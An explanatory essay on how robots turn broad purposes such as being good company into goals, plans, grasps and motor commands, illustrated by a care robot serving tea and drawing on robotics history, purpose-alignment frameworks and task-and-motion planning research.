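# How robots turn broad purposes, such as being sociable or rational, into particular actions

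## What lies between a purpose and a movement?

A computer moves a robot by sending signals to the motors in its joints or wheels many times a second. People rarely say what they want in those terms. They ask for a tidy kitchen, or for company for an elderly parent, and an engineer or the robot's own software has to work out which signals would achieve that for the particular place, time and people involved. Roboticists have worked on this translation since the 1960s. Much of their early success came with requests about as definite as "push that block to the doorway". Requests that a robot be sociable, or that it act rationally (sensibly, given its aims and information), are less definite and harder to translate.

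### From "be good company" to a turning wheel

Staff at a residential home might ask a care robot to be good company for one of the residents. The robot has to bring her tea at four o'clock, her usual time, while she is in the lounge talking with a visitor.

"Be good company" is a *purpose*, something people want from the robot, stated without reference to a particular place or set of objects. It would also apply in another home, with a resident who can't stand tea. A *goal* is a state of affairs in one particular setting that would serve the purpose. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and formalizes it. In its example, the purpose is to have fruit sorted into containers, and the goal is bananas in a basket in one place and apples in a pot in another.

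In the lounge, the robot's goal might be to have the tea within the resident's reach, or to let her conversation go on undisturbed. One could defend either serving now or waiting for a pause as a way of being company. The tea is cooling, and some people would be glad of an excuse to offer their visitor a cup. But Baldassarre and colleagues list "do not interrupt humans while they are talking together" among the conventions that a purpose might carry, which favours waiting. That convention leaves open whether putting a cup down silently counts as interrupting.

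Suppose the robot settles on the goal of having tea within reach at the next pause. It now needs a *task*, a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as carrying this cup to the small table beside her chair. The goal did not determine which cup or table to use, or whether the visitor should get tea too. The task also leaves choices open, such as whether to take the short route between the two chairs or the long one behind the sofa. To carry out the task, the robot uses *skills*, reusable behaviours it can already perform, like grasping a cup or driving to a point. Something has to set their order and details, such as how fast to drive with a full cup and from which side to approach. Even a grasp leaves open how hard the fingers should press from one instant to the next, which only the *motor commands* settle.

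*Hierarchical Control*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, gives code for a delivery robot with a list of named places to visit. The top layer of the program looks up the coordinates of the next place and passes them to a middle layer. The middle layer compares them with the robot's position and chooses left, right or straight ahead, and the bottom layer turns the wheels. Each layer treats everything beneath it as a "virtual body" that takes commands and sends back reports. This keeps each layer simple, but information that a layer doesn't pass down can't affect the layers below. If the tea robot's top layer records that two people are talking but passes down only coordinates, the middle layer will steer the robot right between them.

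In the same code, the top layer allows 200 steps for each place and then moves on to the next one, whether or not the robot has arrived. Nobody would notice this choice on a parcel round, but a tea robot built this way could get stuck on its way to the kitchen and then go on to the lounge without a cup.

### Three places where the translation fails

A *specification* is the written, coded or learned statement of what the robot should achieve and avoid, and it can be wrong. Suppose the request was specified as "tea within the resident's reach by four". A robot that drives between the chairs while she is speaking and puts the cup down at two minutes to four meets that specification exactly. Baldassarre and colleagues describe the same problem in robots that learn by exploring whatever is new to them. They might search a personal bag, break fragile things by handling them, or enter a forbidden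 room, because their drive to explore includes no term for any of these.

*Grounding* means determining which objects, states or actions in the present setting a word refers to. A robot can have the right words and still match them to the wrong things. If the visitor has taken the resident's usual chair, and the robot's software identifies whoever sits there as "the resident", the robot will serve the tea gently and during a pause, but to the visitor. It can also misidentify a "pause" by treating a silence as one when the resident is only searching for a word.

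*Execution* is carrying out a chosen action with a real body, which may not move as the program specified. For example, a robot may close its gripper on a handle, but the handle may slip and the tea spill.

These boundaries are not always clear in practice. If the cup slopped over because nobody had set a lower speed for full cups, the accident could count as a failure of specification or of execution. The distinction is still useful, because a robot is much more likely to notice a failure of execution. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recommends that low-level routines should "fail cognizantly". No routine works every time on a real robot, so the designer should make sure that it at least detects its own failures and lets other parts of the system recover. A gripper can do this, since a sensor can register that it holds nothing. The robot that served the visitor gets no such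 signal. The cup is on the table, a person is within reach and nothing has spilled, so every check passes. The robot that barged in passes its checks too. A robot can compare its movements with its specification, but to compare the specification with the purpose it needs other information about what people wanted, such as the resident's expression or a word from a carer.

### State, policy and reward function

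Engineers often describe these choices in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving a score.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, in whatever detail matters, including the positions of the robot, cup and chairs, the charge in the battery, and who is speaking. In the formalism that Baldassarre and colleagues use, the robot takes an action at each time step, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The robot has only its sensors' observations of the state. If the visitor is close to tears, that is part of the state whether or not a camera detects it.

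A *policy* is a rule or trained network that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. It is usually written π(a | s, g), the probability of choosing action a in state s while pursuing goal g. This notation assumes, for simplicity, that the robot can observe the state directly. A policy can be very small, like the delivery robot's middle layer, which turns the robot left if its whisker sensor touches something and otherwise steers it toward the target.

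A *reward function* is a formula that scores states or actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest total score, and Baldassarre and colleagues measure how well a robot has learned by averaging that total over all the goals a user might set. Suppose a designer gives 100 points for putting tea within reach and subtracts 1 for every second of delay. A robot that waits ninety seconds for a pause in the conversation scores 10, while one that interrupts at once scores 100, so training produces a robot that interrupts. If the designer then subtracts 20 points for an interruption, interrupting at once scores 80, and the best policy is to wait only if a pause is expected within twenty seconds. The designer has, perhaps without meaning to, made an interruption count the same as twenty seconds of delay, even on a day when the visitor brings bad news.

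### What earlier robots contributed

The first long attempt to build all the steps from purpose to movement was Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that researchers at SRI in California worked on from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's reports. The original 1966 plan listed solving "incompletely specified problems" as a primary aim. In these problems, the machine must create intermediate strategies and goals for itself.

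The later version of Shakey, finished in 1971, had five levels. At the bottom was the vehicle with its radio links. Above it were low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT, then intermediate actions such as PUSH and GO TO, which had error correction built in. A planner called STRIPS combined intermediate actions into a sequence that would carry out a given task, and an executive program ran and monitored the sequence. These levels correspond fairly well to task, skill and motor command. The system had no level above the task, which a person supplied. People had also done much of the grounding in advance by setting up what the reports call a "real, but contrived" environment. The objects were plain blocks and wedges in red, grey or white, the floor tiles had no markings that the camera could detect, and the lamps and pale walls left almost no shadows.

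Shakey's 1969 version carried out its plans without checking whether each step had worked. According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, almost all plans of any length failed at some point because of wheel slippage, measurement errors and similar problems. This version fits the sense-plan-act pattern, which Gat describes as dominant until about 1985. Sensors feed a model of the world, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system runs the plan, with no information flowing back the other way. Gat gives two reasons why this approach broke down. First, planning takes time, and the world may change meanwhile (the visitor gets up to leave). Second, if one step has an unexpected result, the later steps run in a situation they were never meant for, so a robot that has failed to grasp the cup still makes the motions of serving it. Researchers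 called the worst cases "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to the central model. In his subsumption architecture of 1986, a designer gets a simple behaviour such as avoiding obstacles working on a real robot, then adds further behaviours that run at the same time and can override signals in the ones below. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks describes the parts as "independent and parallel activity producers" that each deal directly with the world through perception and action. He also reports mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. The tea robot likewise needs a fast link from sensor to wheel to keep clear of a visitor's outstretched foot, because using a model of the lounge would only slow it down.

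The method may not extend to social behavior. Its most ambitious product, by Gat's account, was Herbert, a robot for collecting soda cans, and there is no record of Herbert ever retrieving a can without a fault. Gat also quotes a critique by Hartley, who had worked with the architecture and found that very similar states of the world could call for different responses depending on the context. For example, two people sitting in silence may have finished talking, or one may have just asked a difficult question. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed with Brooks that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what creatures without concepts can do.

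Such robots were also hard to switch to a new purpose. Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989 with about 2,000 bytes of memory in each of its two processors, collected styrofoam cups extremely reliably. Its software was layered, like Brooks's, but its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. Gat says Tooth was not "taskable", because someone had to rewrite its control program to give it a different job. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp make a related complaint that reactive robots in general could not easily guide their reactions towards several long-range goals.

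At least three groups then arrived more or less independently at a design that combines the two approaches. A controller links sensors to motors in tight loops and keeps almost no memory. A sequencer selects which skill should run now, using a record of what has happened so far. A deliberator does slower work, mainly planning, while the other two keep running. In the lounge, the controller would keep the cup level, the sequencer would repeat a missed grasp, and the deliberator would plan a route round the sofa. Robots built this way could both react and accept new tasks, but none of the three parts works out whether being sociable calls for serving tea.

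In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a program could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry leads to more characters, never to a horse or a cup. Harnad thought nearly all of the difficulty lay in picking out the things that symbols refer to. He thought the standard reply, that one need only connect the symbols to the world "in the right way", skipped this problem.

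His own proposal begins with the senses. The system first forms analogue copies of what its sensors receive, which are enough to judge whether two inputs are alike. It then learns to detect the features that distinguish members of a category from things easily confused with them. It gives those categories names and combines the names into descriptions. A robot built this way might tell a long silence from a short one well before it learned to detect that someone has finished speaking.

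Harnad wanted meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter, and researchers still disagree about how to formulate his problem. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) considers Luciano Floridi's and Luc Steels's formulations, then offers its own. Harnad's argument also addressed only symbolic AI, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, so it does not automatically apply to trained neural networks. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), however, still treats text as ungrounded and traces the meaning of verbs like "kick" to what a body can already do. In a care home, a more modest sense of grounding is enough: the robot reaches for the right cup. One current system, described in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), takes a spoken purpose, identifies the objects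 in view and has a language model choose the relevant ones.

### Why "stack the blocks" is easier to hand over

"Stack the blocks" describes a finished state that a robot can check for with a camera. The delivery robot has arrived when its distance from the target falls below a threshold. Being good company has no such end point, because the resident may still want company for the rest of the evening after her tea is served.

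The lack of an end state can't be the whole difficulty. Baldassarre and colleagues give "the battery is sufficiently charged" as an example of a need that designers build into a robot. That need never finishes either, but engineers can specify it easily because a gauge measures the battery's charge. No gauge measures sociality or rationality. Results are a poor substitute because a sensible choice can turn out badly. For example, a robot might reasonably wait for a visitor to pause, but the visitor might talk for an hour.

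Being sociable and being rational also affect how the robot does everything else. When it delivers the tea, its sociability depends on how fast it approaches, which side it comes from and whether it decides to wait. The requirement to be sociable therefore has to reach every level, including those that receive only coordinates and a time limit. Rationality likewise applies both to the choice of route and to how long the robot keeps computing a better one as the tea cools.

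What counts as sociable or rational also depends on the setting. Interrupting a conversation is rude, unless the resident has been trying for some time to end the visit. Going behind the sofa is sensible if the robot is carrying a full cup, but wastes time if the cup is empty.

The difference between "stack the blocks" and "be good company" is one of degree, because both have unstated conditions. Nobody wants a robot to knock over a child on its way to a block, for example. But even without such conditions, a camera can show whether the blocks are stacked, and Shakey's builders could work on tasks of that sort for years. It is hard to name anything left to check in "be good company" once its unstated conditions are removed.

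## How can a purpose be stated so that it fits settings nobody foresaw?

Designers who give a robot its goals one by one will always miss some. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook imagine an owner who sends a household robot to fetch cash from a bank machine. Its designers built it for life indoors, so it has no goals for crossing a road or waiting in a queue. At home it is allowed to take any object its owner wants, and it might do the same at the bank, where taking money is theft. They argue that adding a rule for each such case doesn't help, because foreseeing every case is as hard as foreseeing every goal.

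Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose that people state only the purpose and let the robot derive goals from it in each setting. Their proposal is for open-ended learning robots, which practise skills before anyone tells them what the skills are for. Such a robot keeps practising because of *intrinsic motivation*, a built-in reward for novelty, surprise or growing competence, whether or not the result is useful to anyone. A stated purpose should direct the practice towards useful skills, because a robot with a week to practise in a kitchen might otherwise spend most of it on cupboard doors and then sort fruit badly.

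### Purposes, needs and missions

The framework has three levels: human, robot and domain. A *domain* is a setting together with the robot's body, so the same kitchen is a different domain for a one-armed robot than for a two-armed one. The framework assigns purposes to robots as well as to people.

A robot's purpose is a *need* if the designer hardwired it before the robot started work, and a *mission* if the robot acquired it afterwards. Keeping the battery charged is a need, and designers can also make safety limits high-priority needs. Some needs are only implicit in the code, like a reflex that steers the robot away from obstacles, while others have an explicit score that the robot can weigh against its other purposes. A need can even be to ask people what they want. Missions come from instructions and demonstrations, or the robot generates them to support purposes it already has. For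 example, it might learn to open doors because the people it serves are in other rooms.

The formal version starts with S_d, the set of possible states of domain d. A person has only an observation o of the state, and reduces it to an encoding e, an abstract summary that keeps what matters for the purpose and drops the rest. A utility function U_h scores each encoding. The human purpose is the set of encodings with a score other than zero:

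P_h = { e : U_h(e) ≠ 0 }

This set contains every kind of situation the person cares about, including those with negative scores, which the robot should avoid. In a particular domain, the purpose gives rise to a goal:

G_h,d = { o : enc_h(o) ∈ P_h }

The goal is the set of all views of this one place that the person would sum up as one of those situations. The *state-goal* contains every actual state that would give the person such a view:

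{ s ∈ S_d : obs_h(s) ∈ G_h,d }

The robot has its own sensors and its own encodings. For a need, the designer writes the scores directly. For a mission, the framework uses an alignment function A, which translates the robot's encodings into the person's:

M = { m : A(m) ∈ P_h }, with U_c(m) = U_h(A(m))

The mission contains every one of the robot's summaries that translates into something the person cares about, with the person's score for that thing. The robot's goals and state-goals follow from the mission just as the person's follow from the purpose. *Triangular alignment* holds when the two state-goals coincide, so that the person's purpose and the robot's pick out the same states of the domain.

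### Fruit in two places

Suppose a user wants fruit sorted into containers. Her encodings can be as simple as "fruit in its container", with a utility of 1, and "fruit lying about", with a utility of 0. P_h then contains only the first. In a kitchen with bananas and a basket, her goal is every view that shows the bananas in the basket, and the state-goal is every arrangement of the bananas that would produce such a view, however they lie. In a workshop with apples and a pot, the same P_h picks out the apples in the pot without any new instructions from her.

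The robot needs its own encoding, perhaps "an object of the class *fruit* inside an object of the class *container*", and A has to translate this into "fruit in its container". If the robot's class of containers includes the waste bin, its state-goal in the kitchen is bananas in the basket or in the bin, while hers is only bananas in the basket. The two sets differ, so the robot is not aligned, even if it happens to use the basket every day for a month. Because the purpose applies everywhere, the error also carries over to other settings. In the workshop, the robot may count a bucket of dirty water as a container for the apples.

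The user's state-goal depends on what she can see. A basket with mouldy bananas hidden at the bottom looks the same to her as a good one, so it counts as a success under the definition.

Baldassarre (2025) says in *Open-Ended Learning Robots* that the framework establishes necessary and sufficient conditions for alignment. An engineer can learn from these conditions what has to match, but still has to obtain U_h and A, and a real user can't write either down.

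### "Be good company" in the same notation

Baldassarre and colleagues' framework includes social purposes, such as serving food to people and entertaining children, which aim to change social or psychological states. For the care robot, the encodings might be "the resident is at ease and has what she needs", with a utility of 1, and "she feels intruded on" and "she feels ignored", each with a utility of −1. In the lounge at four o'clock, the positive part of the goal would include a view with the tea in reach, the visitor still talking and nobody annoyed. In a home where the resident can't stand tea, the goal for the same purpose might include a view with the radio on.

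So the notation fits, but nearly all the difficulty is now in enc_h, the step from a view of the room to "at ease". An object detector can do most of this step for fruit, but even the resident's carers may disagree about whether she is at ease. The notation ties enc_h to a particular person, and the carer who gave the instruction may think the resident is content when she is only being polite. The definitions allow for several people with several purposes, but they don't settle whose judgement should count.

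Purposes that depend on how events unfold over time are harder to state in this framework, because a goal is a set of observations, each taken at one moment. At five past four, the lounge looks the same whether the robot waited for a pause in the conversation and came round the sofa or drove between the chairs while someone was speaking. Baldassarre and colleagues treat objectives mainly as end states, and set aside both states that a robot should maintain and processes that it should keep going. This omission matters little for sorting fruit, but keeping people company consists almost entirely of such states and processes.

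A state could include a record of the past, so that the goal becomes "tea in reach, and nobody interrupted since the robot came in". Utility could also accumulate at every moment instead of on arrival. Both repairs are legitimate, but they require U_h to score histories. A two-hour visit, recorded only as "robot speaking" or "robot silent" for each minute, has 2¹²⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁶. Nobody is going to score those one at a time, so the robot would have to generalise from scores for a few evenings to the rest.

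### Getting the purpose across to the robot

The framework divides its problem into four parts: aligning the robot's purposes with people's, arbitrating between competing purposes, grounding purposes in goals, and acquiring the competence to achieve those goals.

Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to align a robot's purposes with what users want. A designer can hardwire the purposes, but must guess correctly what users will want. A user can express them in a shared medium such as language, which is ambiguous. Or the robot can infer them from examples of outcomes that satisfied the user, but this takes many examples and may generalise badly. Rolf and Crook's household robot shows how generalising could go wrong. It notices that a visitor is hungry and kindly cooks beef burgers, but the visitor is a vegetarian.

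In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) built a system in which one language model questions the user until the user confirms its description of the purpose. A second model turns the agreed description into missions, each an end state with a weight. A third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that equals zero when the mission is fulfilled and grows as the robot gets further from fulfilling it. For "red apple on the right side" of the table, the drive was max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position. An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and any apple past the middle gives zero.

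The researchers wrote 15 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", for each of three purposes. They measured how close in meaning the system's final description was to a reference text. Dialogue with the user made the largest difference. A picture of the desired outcome helped when there was no dialogue, but with dialogue it mainly saved time. Users needed an average of three rounds with a picture and four and a half without one, and some text-only conversations took eleven.

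The purposes in the reference texts were narrow. In the one for apples, the robot must grasp the red apple, place it where x exceeds 0.5, and then put the green apple on the other side. By the definitions used for the tea robot, that is a task with its steps already listed. The dialogue recovered a task that the experimenters had in mind, which is useful, but a resident who wants company may have no such steps in mind. The measure, cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, is also coarse, since a description that swapped left and right would probably score nearly as well.

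The apple missions also show the difficulty of expressing everything as end states, since two of the four on the list, the "in hand" ones, are really steps. The list has red apple in hand, red apple on the right, green apple in hand and green apple on the left, with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Once both apples are in place, the hand is empty, so the two "in hand" drives are not zero. A robot that simply minimised the weighted total would never put the green apple down, because letting go raises the green and red "in hand" drives by 1 each, which adds 0.6 and 0.2 to the total. The architecture for which Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote the drives rewards progress along the way, so this need not happen there.

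For stacking cylinders by size, the system failed to produce valid drives in 6 of 15 cases, which Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute to descriptions that stayed ambiguous even after the dialogue. Stacking had been the best task for an earlier version, which Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues tested in *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots*. In that test, 94.3% of the stacking drives were valid, compared with an average of 84.1% across tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier test counted single formulas and the later one counted whole cases. In both tests, someone judged a small number of outputs by hand, and we can't learn much from either about which purposes are hard.

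Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when the description was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest using such disagreement as a cue to question the user again. A robot usually gets no signal that its specification is wrong, and this check takes only a few extra runs. It would miss an error that every run repeats, such as counting the bin as a container.

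The team also tried the system on a physical robot, which had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently needed three or four steps, close to the minimum. The robot in the earlier simulated version succeeded at least 99% of the time. It already had the skills to pick up, place and press, and only had to learn the order.

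### Competing purposes, and how much the robot must be able to do

Each purpose in the framework has a priority, and when the robot can pursue several purposes together, the total utility is the sum of each purpose's utility multiplied by its priority. Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined robot whose mission, to be near a smiling person during the day, has priority 10, while recharging its battery has priority 2. If the robot chooses the larger weighted utility and a visit has a utility of 1, it will leave to recharge only when recharging has a utility above 5. In the scenario, it therefore keeps visiting and risks running out of power. At night, it wanders past a sleeping person and disturbs them. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5, which halves the threshold to 2.5, and gives night visits a negative utility. After that, the robot recharges in time and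 leaves sleeping people alone.

The framework separates the two corrections by design. Priorities set how much a purpose matters compared with other purposes, while utilities rank the outcomes within one purpose. The user arrived at both numbers by watching the robot misbehave. In a care home, the robot would have to wake someone before the user could correct it.

To ground a purpose, the robot must find the objects around it, decide which ones the purpose concerns, and propose states of those objects that would serve the purpose. It then has to learn to bring those states about. The simplest training signal in the framework is 1 for any observation in the goal and 0 for any other. Because P_h can include situations with negative scores, a designer who uses this signal has to put the things to avoid into a separate purpose, or the robot will receive a reward of 1 for them. Using the utility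 itself as the reward avoids this problem.

How competent the robot needs to be depends on what the user intends to ask for. Suppose there are four ways of arranging the stored fruit, and the robot succeeds at them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. If the user will accept any arrangement, the robot can choose one that it achieves nine times in ten. Baldassarre and colleagues call this an extrinsic alignment problem. If she will name the arrangement later, the relevant measure is the average over all four, 0.6, and one of her possible requests will always fail. They call this an intrinsic purpose. Providing company is closer to an intrinsic purpose, since nobody knows in advance what the resident will feel like doing.

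### What the experiments with coloured cubes tested

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) tested an intrinsic purpose of this sort. The experiment builds on LEXA, an open-ended learning system with two policies. The explorer seeks out situations in which several learned predictors give different forecasts of what will happen next, and the achiever learns to reproduce a state given as an image.

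The new system, called purpose-directed open-ended learning, adds a spoken purpose. A language model is used only to pick the relevant objects from an object detector's list of what is on the table. Fixed code then starts the arm near a relevant object and gives the explorer two more rewards, one when the gripper comes within 15 cm of the object and one when the object has risen by at least 5 cm. Each has the same weight as the original reward for novelty.

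The researchers simulated a robot arm on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. They gave it the purpose "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same for green, and the red cube was always a distractor. After practice, they gave it 24 goals as images: 6 arm postures, 2 reaches, 8 pushes and 8 pick-and-place jobs. The goals for objects were divided between the green and blue cubes. A push succeeded if the cube ended within 15 cm of its target, and a placement succeeded if it ended in the correct box. They compared the results with those of LEXA itself and their own reconstruction of ALAN, a successor that rewards changes in the environment and starts the gripper near objects.

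The purpose-directed robot did better than both other systems on goals that involved the cube named in its purpose, and somewhat worse on goals that involved the other cube. It learned to pick up and place its cube, which neither of the other systems even began to learn. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each version had three training runs, except LEXA, which had nine. The cause is also uncertain, because neither of the other systems received a reward for lifting, which is half of pick-and-place. A comparison with a robot rewarded for lifting any cube would show how much the choice of object contributed. Baldassarre also reports higher success on unseen tasks in two simulated manipulation domains.

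Morelli and Santucci (2025), in *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, obtained a similar benefit without a spoken purpose. Their robot favours goals that share features with states that have already earned it a reward, even if those goals have not yet earned one. In a grid world and on a real robot, this method collected more of the rewards that users cared about than intrinsic motivation alone, especially when there were many distracting goals. This is alignment from examples, and it depends on users welcoming similar-looking goals equally, so it could fail with a hungry vegetarian, who looks much like any other hungry visitor.

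These results support only the claim that a robot told which objects matter will practise with them and get better at handling them. In the cube experiment, the language model had to match "blue objects" to a blue cube, with no people present, no conventions to follow and nothing to avoid. The purpose affected the robot's learning only through the choice of objects, since the rewards for approaching and lifting were the same whatever the user said. Given "learn to be good company" and a view of the lounge, a language model might reasonably choose the resident as the relevant object, and the robot would then be rewarded for bringing its gripper within 15 cm of her and lifting her 5 cm off her chair.

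## How does a robot turn a goal into a plan its body can carry out?

To achieve a goal, such as putting tea within the resident's reach, a robot needs a sequence of actions. A classical planner finds one by searching. It starts from a description of the current situation, works out what each available action would change, and looks for a sequence that achieves the goal.

Planning is difficult because there are so many possible situations. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a robot, a pizza and a book. Five variables record where each of them is, what the robot is holding and whether the pizza is cooked. The variables have only 19 possible values in total, but these combine into 600 states, and a second book would raise the number to 4,000. Planners therefore generate states as needed from short descriptions of the actions, instead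 of listing them all in advance.

STRIPS, the planner that Shakey used, set the pattern for these descriptions. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts that it makes false and a list of facts that it makes true. For the tea robot, one action might be "pick up the cup from the counter":

- Preconditions: the robot is at the counter, its hand is empty, and the cup is on the counter.
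- Makes false: its hand is empty, the cup is on the counter.
- Makes true: the robot is holding the cup.

The planner can work backwards from the goal that the cup is on the side table. Only the action "put down the cup" achieves this, and it requires the robot to be at the side table holding the cup. To hold the cup, the robot must first pick it up, which it must do at the counter. The plan therefore has four steps: go to the counter, pick up the cup, go to the side table, and put down the cup.

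### Recipes for larger tasks

A planner of this kind accepts any sequence of actions that makes the goal true. If the robot can also push wheelchairs, it could bring the tea within reach by wheeling the resident into the kitchen. With *hierarchical task networks*, or HTNs, a designer can exclude such plans, because the planner accepts only plans built from recipes the designer has written. These recipes, called methods, break a compound task into smaller ones. A method for "serve tea" might be to fetch a cup, carry it to the side table, wait for a pause and put the cup down. "Fetch a cup" would have methods of its own. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks with their parts until only directly executable actions remain, then looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

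HTNs can also express activities that have no distinctive end state. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, give the example of a round trip to New York, which ends where it began. So does a robot's visit to the resident if it sits with them for half an hour and then returns to its charger. A network can also require a condition to hold throughout an interval, such as that nobody is interrupted between the robot's arrival and its departure. Such a condition was hard to express when goals were defined as end states.

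This expressiveness makes planning harder. Erol and colleagues proved that whether a plan exists is undecidable in general, meaning no program can answer correctly for every set of tasks and methods. A program can eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. The problem remains undecidable even if every method has at most two steps in a fixed order.

The proof uses grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Methods can imitate grammar rules, because both replace one item with a sequence of others. Erol and colleagues put the rules of two grammars into one planning problem and alternate them, so that the second has to match each symbol the first produces. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and computer scientists already knew that no program can decide this for every pair of grammars. Ordinary STRIPS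 planning avoids the problem when the number of states is finite, because a plan never needs to pass through the same state twice. A compound task, however, may require the robot to return to a state any number of times.

Several restrictions make the question decidable. The first ranks the tasks so that every method breaks a task only into lower-ranked ones. If "serve tea" can lead to "fetch a cup", then "fetch a cup" can never lead back to "serve tea". The second puts the tasks in every network in a fixed sequence, so that steps from different tasks can't interleave. The time needed then grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem if the descriptions contain no variables, and at most doubly exponentially if they do. The third allows at most one compound task in each network, after all the directly executable ones, which makes HTN planning about as hard as STRIPS planning. If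 there are no compound tasks, the planner only has to schedule known actions.

These are worst cases, and a recipe for tea is short and easy to rank. But a fixed sequence would be inconvenient in a care home, because the robot couldn't put the kettle on for one resident while taking a cup to another. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that planning also becomes decidable if the planner may insert actions that no recipe mentions. The designer then loses some control, since the planner might, for example, have the robot push the visitor's chair out of its way.

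### From symbols to grasps and paths

A plan can leave a lot undecided even when the robot can directly execute every step. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a symbolic plan can have the robot pick up an object before putting it down without settling the robot's position, its grip, its direction of approach or whether there is room to move the object through. *Task and motion planning* treats these choices and the order of the steps as parts of one problem.

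In the survey by Garrett and colleagues, planning starts with a *plan skeleton*, a sequence of symbolic steps with blanks for the physical details. "Pick up the cup" has three blanks: the configuration q of the robot's joints, the position and orientation p of the cup, and the grasp g, which is how the hand is placed relative to the cup. These values must be consistent, so if the robot is in configuration q and holds the cup with grasp g, the cup must be at p.

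To fill in the blanks, the robot first takes p from its sensors and tries a grasp. The grasp determines the hand's required position and orientation, which together take six numbers to describe. An arm with seven joints therefore has only one degree of freedom left. The robot calculates its joint angles from those six numbers, because angles chosen at random would almost never put the hand in the right place.

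The robot then needs a path to that configuration. A path is a continuous function τ from the interval [0, 1] to the possible joint configurations. It must start at the present configuration, τ(0) = q₀, end at the required one, τ(1) = q, and have no collisions along the way. Once the robot is holding the cup, the cup counts as part of its body and must also avoid collisions.

If the robot finds no path, it tries other joint angles for the same grasp, then other grasps, and finally another skeleton. A choice can also fail several steps later, because the grasp that picks up the cup also has to work for putting it down. In an example from *TAMPAgent* (2026), a robot holding an apple knows where the bowl is, but can't place the apple anywhere in it with its current grasp from where it stands. The planner detects this before the arm moves and adds a step to move closer.

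When a robot concludes that no grasp exists, it has usually just failed to find one. According to Garrett and colleagues, the most widely used motion planners cannot detect that a problem is impossible. Under certain conditions, many planners that use random sampling will almost certainly find a path if one exists and they run for long enough, but they have no way to determine when to stop. A robot therefore needs a limit on its search. The system in *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* (2026) tries an action a fixed number of times and then excludes it from the next symbolic plan. Its lower-level search can still return to the action, in case the limit was too strict. This system's symbolic plan is only a guide and need not be feasible, so even a language model could write it.

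### The cup behind the jug

Suppose the cup is on the kitchen counter with a jug in front of it, the wall behind it and a cupboard above. The planner produces the same four-step plan as before, which is valid because the robot can get to the counter, its hand is empty and the cup is on the counter. But every grasp fails. The fingers hit the jug if the robot reaches from the front, and its forearm hits the cupboard if it reaches from above. A toaster blocks the left side, and the robot would have to stand where the fridge is to reach in from the right.

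If the robot planned again with the same facts, it would get the same plan, so it has to turn the failure into a fact that the symbolic planner can use. *An Anytime Hierarchical Approach for Stochastic Task and Motion Planning* (2021) does this with facts that name the object obstructing a particular movement. In the kitchen, the new fact is that the jug obstructs the reach for the cup. Picking up the cup now has an unmet precondition, which the robot can meet by moving the jug. The new plan has six steps: go to the counter, pick up the jug, put it by the sink, pick up the cup, go to the side table, put down the cup. Garrett and colleagues show a real robot doing something similar. It moves a green block so that it can grasp a blue cup and pour out the contents.

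The goal doesn't include the jug, and planners leave anything outside the goal free to end up in any state. The planner will accept any stable spot for the jug that the arm can reach, including on top of the resident's newspaper.

If there is no clean cup in the kitchen, moving other objects won't help the robot serve tea. *Search, Ground, Plan* (2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of failure: finding no object that can fill a role in the task, and finding no plan for the objects chosen.

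Facts of this kind can also make a plan slightly more considerate of people. When a robot can't use a route, *EvoPlan* (2026) may report "no safe approach", meaning that the only available routes pass too close to a person. If the tea robot got this report about the gap between the two chairs, its planner would look for an alternative. But the report is based only on distance, so it would be the same whether the two people were talking or asleep.

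### What the downward refinement property saves

Planning takes a lot of computation if the planner often has to go back and change its abstract plan. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes the condition under which it never has to. A planning hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can complete every abstract plan in detail without changing any higher-level decision.

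Suppose a planner must choose from ten sequences of steps, ten grasps for each sequence and ten paths for each grasp. With the property, it checks at most ten sequences, keeps one that works and never has to reconsider it. It then does the same for the grasps and the paths, for a total of about 30 checks. Without the property, a sequence may look fine until the last path fails, so the planner may have to try up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations.

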